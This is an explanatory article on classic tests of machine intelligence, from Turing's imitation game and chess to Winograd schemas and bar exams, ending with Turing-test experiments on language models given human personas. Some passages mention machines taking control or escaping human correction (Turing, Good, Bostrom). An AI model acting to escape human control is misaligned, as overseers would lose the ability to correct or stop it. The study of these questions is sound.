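# Classic tests of machine intelligence: what writers expected when machines passed them, and what followed

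## The tests and the argument built on them

Tests of machine intelligence are tasks that researchers and philosophers have proposed as signs that a computer thinks, or that it can match people across the range of intellectual work. The best known is the Turing test, a text-only guessing game from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Later proposals required a machine to work out what a pronoun refers to. People have also treated success at chess as evidence of machine intelligence since the 1950s, and more recently success at bar exams. Between 2019 and 2025, computer programs passed some version of the conversation, pronoun and examination tests. Some early writers on AI had expected machines of human ability to transform science and work soon after they appeared. No change on that scale followed at once, and it remains unclear whether the tests were poor evidence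 of intelligence or whether such intelligence changes the world more slowly than those writers thought.

The programs that passed the tests are language models. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text. It learns statistical patterns in order to predict the next word, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. To write a reply, the model estimates which words could plausibly come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on people's reactions to its replies enables it to answer questions, converse and carry out tasks.

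### Conversation, common sense and examinations

In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Experimenters today mostly use a simpler version, in which the interrogator must pick the human from two hidden parties, one human and one machine. In both versions, typing prevents the interrogator from judging by voice or appearance. The interrogator may ask about anything, and Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions involve a sonnet, an addition and a chess endgame. The imagined witness declines to write the sonnet and, after thirty seconds' thought, gets the sum wrong. A machine can therefore pass without being brilliant,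 as long as its answers on any subject could believably come from an ordinary person.

Critics of the game disliked how much it rewards evasion. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complain in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that a machine must invent a height and a pair of parents to pass, and that it can hide behind jokes and small talk. Their alternative tests common sense with Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque first proposed this test in 2011, according to Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," for example, "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" becomes the suitcase. Because the surrounding words stay the same, a program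 that merely counts which words tend to occur together should do no better than guess. A contestant sees one sentence from each pair and has to score about as well as people do, which means close to 100%.

Professional examinations have no founding paper of this sort. They are appealing tests because societies already trust them. In the United States, for instance, the bar examination helps decide who may practise law. Examiners infer broad competence from several hours of answers. This inference mostly holds for human candidates, because someone who can analyse an unfamiliar legal dispute on paper can nearly always follow a meeting and learn how a new office works. A machine has to be tested for such abilities separately, because it might answer the examination questions well without having any of the other abilities that accompany this skill in people.

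### The argument in three steps

The case for expecting upheaval from a passed test has this form, where T stands for any of the tests:

1. A machine passes T.
2. Whatever passes T has general intelligence.
3. General intelligence soon brings upheaval.

General intelligence here means the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar intellectual tasks about as well as a person. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with this ability. Anyone who accepts all three steps must expect upheaval soon after a machine passes T. If a machine has passed T and no upheaval has followed within the time that "soon" allows, then step 2 or step 3 is false. The absence of upheaval does not by itself show which. If the machine passed only an easier version of T, both steps could still be true.

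The chain is a reconstruction, since its steps usually come from different authors. Levesque and colleagues make claims only about step 2. They first claim that anything that answers a series of their questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense that we reserve for people. They then retreat to the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. Neither claim is about what such a machine would do to the world.

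Much of the literature on step 3 does not mention tests. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, Muehlhauser (2016) reviews old AI forecasts and collects the statements of the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good reasoned that a sufficiently capable machine could start designing a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, people would hand the problems of science and technology to machines, and human work would no longer be necessary. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the twentieth century would see an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any person in every intellectual activity. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

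A more famous quotation, which *Life* magazine attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970, has machines going from average human ability to incalculable power in a few months. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser finds so many errors in the article that it is poor evidence of what anyone in the field believed.

Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of the field, was optimistic about machines but did not accept step 3. He predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest relative advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. As Muehlhauser notes, it is doubtful that Simon had anything like AGI in mind, but the economic point holds either way. An employer who could use a machine for everything may still do better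 to use it for some things and hire people for the rest.

The definition of general intelligence also affects how hard each step is to defend. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition makes step 3 much easier to defend, since a system that outperforms people at most paid work would almost certainly affect the economy before long. But it makes step 2 hard to defend, because no conversation or set of pronoun questions comes near to measuring most paid work. Money has also depended on the term. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

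### Three ways to read a milestone

A milestone here is an achievement that someone named in advance as a sign of general intelligence. Step 2 as written makes T a *sufficient milestone*, one that only a generally intelligent system could reach. Turing held a similar view about thinking. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly at his game, but he saw no need to worry about that objection if a machine played the game well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly says that Turing treated success in the game as sufficient but not necessary for thinking, which means that a machine that fails might still think.

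Philosophers have mostly rejected the claim that passing the Turing test proves a machine is intelligent. Their standard objection is that intelligence requires something beyond the behaviour an interrogator sees, so a machine could in principle show the behaviour without being intelligent. Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, treats this as the conventional wisdom but describes an equally strong intuition that if a machine passed a real, full-scale Turing test, only orneriness would lead us to deny that it was intelligent. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because passing the test could be very good evidence of intelligence without being logical proof.

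For other writers, a milestone is only a *herald*, an achievement they expect shortly before general intelligence but do not treat as proof that it has arrived. A herald can be a narrow program, provided that the advances behind it are about to produce a general one.

The remaining reading concerns the task. A task is *AI-complete* if solving it would require, or amount to, solving all of human-level AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in a very large class. The analogy is loose, because computer scientists have proofs that link the NP-complete problems to one another, whereas calling a task AI-complete expresses a belief about how hard it is. The term also applies to a whole task, such as understanding language, and a test can only sample a task.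 Even if understanding language is AI-complete, a program might answer fifty pronoun questions correctly with a method that doesn't work for most of language.

### What happened with chess

Chess shows how the three readings differ, because people applied all of them to the game and one event then tested them. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), quotes the sentence from a later paper by Simon and shows how widely people shared this view. Skill at chess had long counted as a sign of general intelligence in people.

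The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the sufficient-milestone reading most clearly in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would be one of the "programs of general intelligence", liable to get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the prediction struck him as far-fetched even at the time.

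Simon's 1957 forecasts fit the herald reading better. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and said separately that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He gave no date for the second forecast and did not claim that winning the chess title would prove it had come true.

Many of their colleagues treated chess as something like AI-complete, although the term did not yet exist. According to Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that a few great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, and that one could isolate those principles in chess and then apply them elsewhere. A program that played only chess would have refuted Hofstadter's view, but it would have been consistent with theirs if its method carried over to other problems.

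On May 11, 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who had never lost an official match, was tied with IBM's computer Deep Blue going into the last of their six games, as Distillations' *Thinking Machines* recounts. Deep Blue won the match. It was one of a line of programs that play by search. Such a program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a limited depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. This method is called minimax. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning skips any branch that can no longer affect the choice. Nobody can search the whole game, since a typical one has more than 10^130 possible continuations, so the strength of these programs came from searching quickly and discarding the right branches.

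Hofstadter's reading proved wrong as soon as Deep Blue won, because the program could not talk about poetry or anything else. The hope that chess would yield the general principles of intelligence also went largely unmet. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental theoretical insights, and that brute-force search drew researchers away from methods with wider use. The herald reading is harder to judge, because it can be shown wrong only after a stated time has passed, and people who call an achievement a herald seldom state one. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and general intelligence did not follow within the next ten.

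The engineer Claude Shannon wrote in a 1950 paper, quoted by Ensmenger, that solving the problem of machine chess would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by thinking. People narrowed the meaning, and chess counted for less in discussions of intelligence after 1997, according to Scientific American. Hofstadter himself came to argue that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it. Redrawing it was justified in this case, because the 1997 match had shown that a machine could play superb chess and have no other ability. Doing the same for language models is harder to justify, because a single model, GPT-4, has met versions of both the conversation test and the examination test, whereas Deep Blue was built for the one milestone it met.

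### What would count as upheaval

Upheaval means change that is large, fast and caused by AI. A rise in unemployment that a recession would have produced anyway does not qualify, even if many employers blame AI for it. The change can occur in four areas, and it can occur in some without occurring in the others.

- Public belief: most people come to see machines as thinking or as dangerous, and they vote, protest or live differently because of it. A passing news story is too little. Turing expected a mild form of this, a shift in educated opinion by the end of the century.
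- Work and the economy: employment, wages or output move well outside their normal range across many occupations. The decline of a single trade is an ordinary event in economic history.
- The pace of AI research: AI systems take over enough of the work of building better AI systems that progress itself speeds up markedly. This is the first stage of Good's explosion, and it could be well under way inside a few companies before outsiders noticed much.
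- Human control over machines: people lose the practical ability to correct or stop AI systems whose actions have serious effects. Individual malfunctions that operators catch and reverse are warnings of this kind of upheaval, and fall short of it.

A claim that nothing happened should therefore include an area and a date. In November 2025, Scientific American remarked that the success of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the Turing test had barely made the news. That remark is evidence about public belief in the months after the test. It is not evidence of how fast research was moving inside the laboratories, and it cannot establish what happened in 2026.

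### When machines met the tests

The date when a machine first passed the Turing test depends on the version of the test. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a two-party game, in which the interrogator talks to one hidden party and judges whether it is human. Turing's original version has three parties, and machines passed it later. The years for chess are included for comparison.

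| Test | Proposed | First met | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-champion chess | 1950s | 1997 | Deep Blue |
| Turing test, two-party | a simplified form of the 1950 game | 2024 | GPT-4 |
| Turing test, three-party | 1950 | 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | Language models with extra training on similar questions |
| Bar examination (simulated) | no single proposal | 2023 | GPT-4 |

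## What earlier writers expected of a machine that could converse

Many writers have argued that a machine able to hold an ordinary conversation would be intelligent, but far fewer expected such a machine to transform the world. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Ned Block and the psychologist Robert French argued only about whether it would think. Alan Turing and I. J. Good expected machines to overtake people, but neither said that success in conversation would trigger this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined the two claims in 2002, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to doing so in 2014. If a machine passes a conversation test and no upheaval follows, that counts against forecasts like Kurzweil's but not against most of the other writers' views.

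### Turing's two forecasts

In his 1950 paper Turing made two forecasts. The first was that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the parties correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer.

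Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the 70% figure was a prediction, although people often take it for a pass mark. The standard in Turing's paper compares the interrogators' errors with those they make when a man imitates a woman. Interrogators would still correctly identify a machine that only just fulfilled the prediction 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Turing thought full success was much further off. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying it would take at least a hundred years.

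Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He had just called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, so he was predicting a change in how people talk, not that anyone would prove the answer to be yes. People could start talking this way even if no machine did well at the game, or refuse to even if one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise separates whether machines would reach the 70% figure from what we should conclude if they did.

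Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the 1950 paper, said that Turing meant it less as penetrating philosophy than as propaganda, to get philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. That may be why the paper says so little about consequences. Turing did consider the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He replied that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

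### Machines that overtake people

A year later, on 15 May, the BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). His main claim was that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, so does every digital computer, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine that moves between distinct states. He repeated his forecast for the end of the century, and this time compared the game to an oral examination with typed questions and answers.

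Turing then asked where thinking machines would leave us. He thought that even if people could keep them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. The danger of being surpassed, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He had predicted that machines would play the imitation game well in about fifty years, so he can hardly have expected upheaval to follow soon after a machine learned to converse.

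In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk he gave on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing supposed that people had built machines that learn from experience and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machines had begun to think, he argued, they would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage we should have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing was plainly forecasting an upheaval in human control over machines, but he put no date on it and did not say that success at the imitation game would signal it.

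Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime code-breaker, proposed a mechanism for the forecast. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives a short economic argument for the step from human ability to something far beyond it. A critic had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. That machine would set off the explosion he had described in 1959, which he now called an "intelligence explosion". People would need to invent nothing more, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was willing to value it at a million times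 as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but he noted that the value could be positive or negative.

Good treated fluency in ordinary language as a requirement for the first ultraintelligent machine, not as a test of it. He thought the machine would have to use language with great facility, or learn to, so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also suspected that natural language, or something like it, was essential to scientific imagination. In his account, however, the intelligence explosion comes from the machine's ability to design machines, so a program that could converse like an ordinary person but could not do engineering would meet the language requirement without causing an explosion.

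### Dennett's quick probe

The most careful argument that a short conversation can reveal general intelligence is in Dennett's essay *Can Machines Think?* (1985). Dennett thought that people had misunderstood and misused the test, as Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, told readers of an early AI mailing list. Philosophers had treated it as a definition of thinking and gone looking for imaginary exceptions. Dennett treated it as a practical test, so severe that nothing able to pass it fairly would disappoint us elsewhere. He called the idea behind it the quick-probe assumption. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

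1. The interrogator may ask about anything, and the contestant does not know the questions in advance.
2. Answering even an ordinary question well draws on many abilities at once.
3. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to prepare the replies beforehand.
4. So a contestant that does well on a few free questions would very probably have done well on the countless others that the interrogator might have asked.
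5. Nothing could do well across that whole range without being able to perform indefinitely many other intelligent actions.
6. So nothing without general intelligence could pass.

Much of the argument depends on premise 2. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a blog review of the collection that reprints the essay, lists some of the abilities involved: experience of living in the world, a sense of humour and a grasp of the context behind a question. Dennett's own example, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a committee that denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, or because "they" feared it. To tell who "they" are in each version, a reader has to know something about committees, demonstrators and what each is likely to want.

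Simple arithmetic shows why premise 4 is plausible. A machine that can handle only half of the questions an interrogator might fairly ask will get through ten chosen at random about once in a thousand tries. A machine that can handle nine in ten will get through twenty about 12% of the time. So a few questions are enough to expose a narrow program, and somewhat more will expose a fairly broad one.

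Dennett's inference assumes that the interrogator's questions are a random sample. Turing's rules let the interrogator ask about anything but do not require varied questions, so the strength of the inference depends on what the interrogator chooses to ask. If an interrogator spends five minutes on the weather and the contestant's weekend, the answers are weak evidence of whether the contestant knows chemistry or can follow an argument.

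Dennett compared the imitation game to a quick test for a great city, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a place that has all of them nearly always has the theatres, shops and universities of a great city as well. Such a test is less reliable when the thing being tested was built to pass it. A small town, for example, could hire an orchestra and borrow a Rembrandt, and would have a motive to do so if the test carried a prize.

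Conversation can't directly establish premise 5. Typed answers can show that a contestant knows how a conference is organised, but they are weaker evidence that it could organise one, which takes months of remembering what was agreed and noticing what has gone wrong. In people the two abilities usually go together. The argument depends on the same being true of machines, which is an empirical question.

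Dennett defended only the unrestricted test, and he worried that people were already trusting programs on the basis of less demanding versions. In 1985 he was confident that no computer would pass the unrestricted test in the next twenty years. He wrote that a computer might well become world chess champion by then, or even win a Nobel Prize in physics, so he evidently thought conversation was harder. He drew no conclusion about how a machine that passed would affect society. In the foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he was still calling the test a "conversation-stopper", a way to end an argument about definitions.

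### Block's machine of stored replies

Four years before Dennett's essay, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine that would pass the test without any intelligence. The paper defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block first strengthens the test to avoid arguing about gullible judges. He then uses the machine as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

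Block imagines a machine that draws its replies from recorded conversations. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can answer anything for an hour, because any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

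Block supports this with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever. Good had a similar worry that a real program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game so that memorised openings would be useless.

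The obvious objection is that such a machine would be too large, and Block himself gives the numbers. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, a figure Block calls utterly arbitrary, and an hour's test takes a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing the replies as a branching tree, with one reply to each possible remark, saves space, but on the same assumptions the tree has 10^90 branches after the interrogator's sixth remark, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

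Block answers that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. He succeeds in this, and Shieber agrees that such a machine is conceivable and that passing the test is therefore not logical proof of intelligence. But premise 3 of the quick-probe argument is about what anyone could build, so a machine larger than the universe doesn't refute it. Shieber's reply to Block also relies on the difference between what is conceivable and what can physically exist. He argues that, on extremely weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing the test is statistical proof that the contestant is not looking up its answers. He adds that this refutes only Block's argument, and that a different argument against the test might work.

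Block has another answer, which is more troublesome for Dennett. Block's machine is perfect, but people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A machine that had to do only as well as most people might manage with a limited vocabulary, a modest store of replies and tricks like those of the early chatbot ELIZA, which could pick out the word "father" and ask about the user's father. Block admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion of possibilities. The objection from size therefore still holds for a long test by a determined interrogator, though it may not hold for five minutes of small talk.

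A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes what the example shows even if such a machine could exist. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without appeal to its inner workings. Block had considered one way the behaviour might reveal this, which is that a machine whose tapes were recorded last year cannot discuss this morning's news. He replied that an intelligent castaway could not either.

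Some readers think language models are real examples of Block's machine. Mealing (2024), a philosophy blogger, suggests that Dennett's point about the number of combinations may no longer matter, because the computer's database already contains the ones it is likely to need. The figures above rule this out for any conversation longer than a few unpredictable exchanges. A language model can answer remarks that nobody has ever recorded, so it must have generalised from its training text in some way. The question that remains from Block's paper is whether it does so in a way that deserves to be called intelligent.

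### French and the need for human experience

French, by contrast, thought the test far too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, citing Dennett in support. But he argued that the test had no practical use, because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

French's parable concerns an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they settle on a test. If they can never tell a machine from a seagull on a pair of radar screens, the machine certainly flies. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail the test, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds. It is a test for flying like a seagull, and French thinks the imitation game is likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

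An interrogator would expose the machine by asking what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations built up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The interrogator could measure such effects on a group of volunteers the day before, give both contestants the same task and pick as human the one whose timings are closer to the average. If critics found this unfair, she could instead ask the contestants to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers will find the cereal's name awful and the bear's rather sweet, although neither word is in any dictionary. She could also ask how well dry leaves serve as hiding places, which French would rate about 4. A being just like us except with eyes on its knees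 would have had different experiences of bicycles and long trousers, and enough questions of this kind would reveal the difference.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, went further, arguing that no computer without our experience of the world could pass a rigorously administered test, and that the questions could reveal even physical differences between the contestants.

French makes a good case that no programmer could write all these associations into a machine by hand. But his conclusion also depends on there being no other way to acquire them short of living a human life. People's writing reflects their associations. Children hide in leaves in stories, and words that sound like "ugly" and "snuggly" appear in recognisable contexts. A program that learned from enough text might pick up much of this pattern without having seen a leaf. French did not consider this possibility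 in any detail in 1990, when no program had learned from nearly enough text. His test of reaction times is easier to answer, because a machine in a typed conversation can choose when to reply, as Turing's imaginary witness does when it waits thirty seconds before giving the wrong answer to a sum.

Even if French were right, his argument would not weaken the evidence a pass provides. It shows that an intelligent machine might fail, as a helicopter fails the seagull test. By his own account, a machine that passed a rigorous version would have human intelligence. He adds to the quick-probe argument a description of how hard the interrogator would have to press. The interrogator would need to poll volunteers the day before, on topics such as breakfast cereals, and few people chatting for five minutes will have done that.

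### Kurzweil and Kapor

Kurzweil had been predicting that machines would pass the test since his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, but he expected people to dispute the result. In *Passing the Turing Test*, he wrote two imaginary newspaper reports of the event. In the first, the founders of AI celebrate and its critics concede. In the second, which he thought much more likely, the critics complain that the judge was inexperienced and the interview too short. By contrast, *Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to the 1950 paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a doubtful judgement into an indisputable result.

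He divided the achievement into levels. At Level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, amid controversy about method. He expected the first reports of this in the 2000s, followed by several decades of dispute. He placed Level 4, at which no reasonable person familiar with the field would still object, between 2020 and 2070. Anyone who accepted this scheme would not have expected a first pass to change much.

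By 2002 Kurzweil was bolder. He had publicly bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and each man published an essay explaining why he would win. Kurzweil's *A Wager on the Turing Test* makes three predictions beyond the bet.

His first claim is that no set of methods simpler than those underlying human intelligence could get a machine through a properly designed test. This is Dennett's conclusion, and it depends on the words "properly designed". The second is that people would come to accept the machine as conscious. This resembles Turing's forecast about educated opinion but is stronger, since someone may speak casually of a machine "thinking" without believing that it feels anything.

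Kurzweil's third prediction was that once machines matched the range and subtlety of human intelligence, they would "necessarily soar past" it. He reasoned that the technology would keep accelerating and that machines can share what they know instantly, while people have to learn everything for themselves. His three predictions together thus lead from passing the test to upheaval. But "necessarily" is too strong. Fast sharing helps a machine that already matches people in every area, and a conversation test shows such a match only if the first prediction is true. Faster hardware also doesn't guarantee further progress if the remaining problems are not hardware problems.

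Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, accepted the test as fair but denied that a machine would pass it in time. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these rely on retaining and recalling facts. He argued that conversation was different because people have bodies and senses, their feelings shape what they can think, and they are conscious of themselves. In his view, a machine with none of this could not have human experiences, and a smart judge would expose it by asking about them.

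Kapor's best argument is about learning. Kurzweil expected the machine to learn by reading scanned books and other printed matter. Kapor replied that most human knowledge comes from experience, and that much of it is tacit, meaning that nobody has ever put it into words, so a machine could not learn it from books. He allowed that a scanned library might produce a kind of idiot savant, but thought a judge could easily tell it from an ordinary person.

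This argument is weakened by the fact that the judge sees only text. Knowledge that people cannot put into words does not help them in a typed conversation, and others have often written about the kind they can, such as how a cold lake feels or what embarrassment does to the face. Kapor's argument holds only if a clever judge can draw out a great deal that people are able to type but hardly anyone has typed before. French's questions about invented words are the best candidates, but neither man showed that a machine that learns from text could not answer such questions.

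Kapor's other objections were to Kurzweil's proposed method, which was to scan the brain, work out the algorithms in each region and run them on a computer. Kapor replied that nobody knew whether information processing was all there was to the mind, given how closely the brain interacts with hormones and emotion. He also pointed to the field's record, in which companies built on rule-based "expert systems" had boomed and collapsed in the 1980s. These objections have less force against a conversing machine built another way.

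### Bostrom on language

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the same expectation. He wrote that if somebody created an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult, they would in all likelihood either have already created one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be a very short step from it. The remark comes in a discussion of AI-complete problems. Nearby, Bostrom cautioned that chess had turned out to need only a surprisingly simple algorithm, and he allowed that other abilities, even general reasoning, might turn out the same way.

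Bostrom's remark applies only to a machine that understands as well as an adult does, which requires more than fooling an interrogator. An adult who understands a contract can say what it implies for a case its drafters never considered, and can notice a month later that someone has broken it. A machine could pass a five-minute conversation test without being able to do either.

Bostrom expected upheaval, and most of the book is about it. He argued that machines of human ability would probably lead to superintelligence, perhaps very quickly, and that people might then be unable to control the result. That argument starts from general intelligence and does not use a conversation test. His sentence about language connects language to general intelligence, but he does not say how long the "very short step" would take, so it is hard to say how long a delay would count as evidence against his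 claim.

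## Passing as human in conversation: what the experiments found

In 2014, a chatbot named Eugene Goostman became the first machine to make headlines for passing the Turing test, though critics immediately disputed the result. At a competition held by the University of Reading, it persuaded 33% of the judges, in five-minute typed conversations, that it was human. The Daily Dot reported the organisers' announcement that a computer had passed the true Turing test for the first time, and gave the pass mark as more than 30%. Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, which helped because gaps in knowledge and changes of subject are unsurprising in a boy that age. Fortune (2022) described the contest as a stripped-down version of the test, and reported the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that it had brought general intelligence no closer.

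Kurzweil rejected the result, even though he would win his bet with Kapor if a machine passed the test by 2029. In a statement reprinted by the blog Integral Options (2014), he called Goostman roughly typical of the chatbots of the day and said he had seen better. He thought much of the problem was that Turing had never specified the rules of the test.

A more convincing experiment would have to compare the machine directly with real people and show that the judges were paying attention.

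### The three-party experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) followed a two-party study by the same researchers. In that earlier study, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and the later GPT-4o 77% of the time, when the models were instructed to play a character. An interrogator in a two-party game can give every machine a perfect score by judging everyone to be human. The three-party game prevents this because the interrogator must choose between a person and a machine, so each vote for the machine is also a vote against a real person.

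The experiment first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. It had 284 participants: 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, knew that a machine was behind one of them, and had up to five minutes to question both. The interrogator then picked the human, rated their confidence in the choice and gave a reason for it. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen had 1,023 games to analyse. The typical conversation was eight messages long, with about four from each side.

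A machine's *win rate* is the share of these games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. If interrogators cannot tell the two witnesses apart, the win rate will be about 50%.

Two of the machines, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, each played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer set added the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. Both sets also included the human players' instructions, a description of the interface, some news from after the model's training ended, and local knowledge such as the students' current courses. The software delayed each reply according to its length, so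 that typing speed would not reveal which player was a machine.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4o with only the shorter instructions. The last system was ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which they included as a check on the interrogators. If the interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked ELIZA as the human in about half its games.

| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, overall | Interrogators right, overall |
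|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not guessing, but this is modest reassurance because ELIZA's stock phrases are easy to notice. GPT-4o is a better check because it writes fluently, and interrogators still identified it as a machine almost four times in five.

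It is hard to establish that a machine has "passed", because this means showing that its win rate does not differ from 50%, and almost any difference can go undetected in a small enough sample. Among the online participants, for instance, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games. Jones and Bergen correctly report that this is not significantly below chance, but with so few games, a true win rate of 35% would also fit the result. LLaMa's 45% among the students, from 108 games, is weak evidence of a pass for the same reason.

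GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games, and its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators did worse than chance against it. Each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 at most once, so a few gullible people could not have produced the result.

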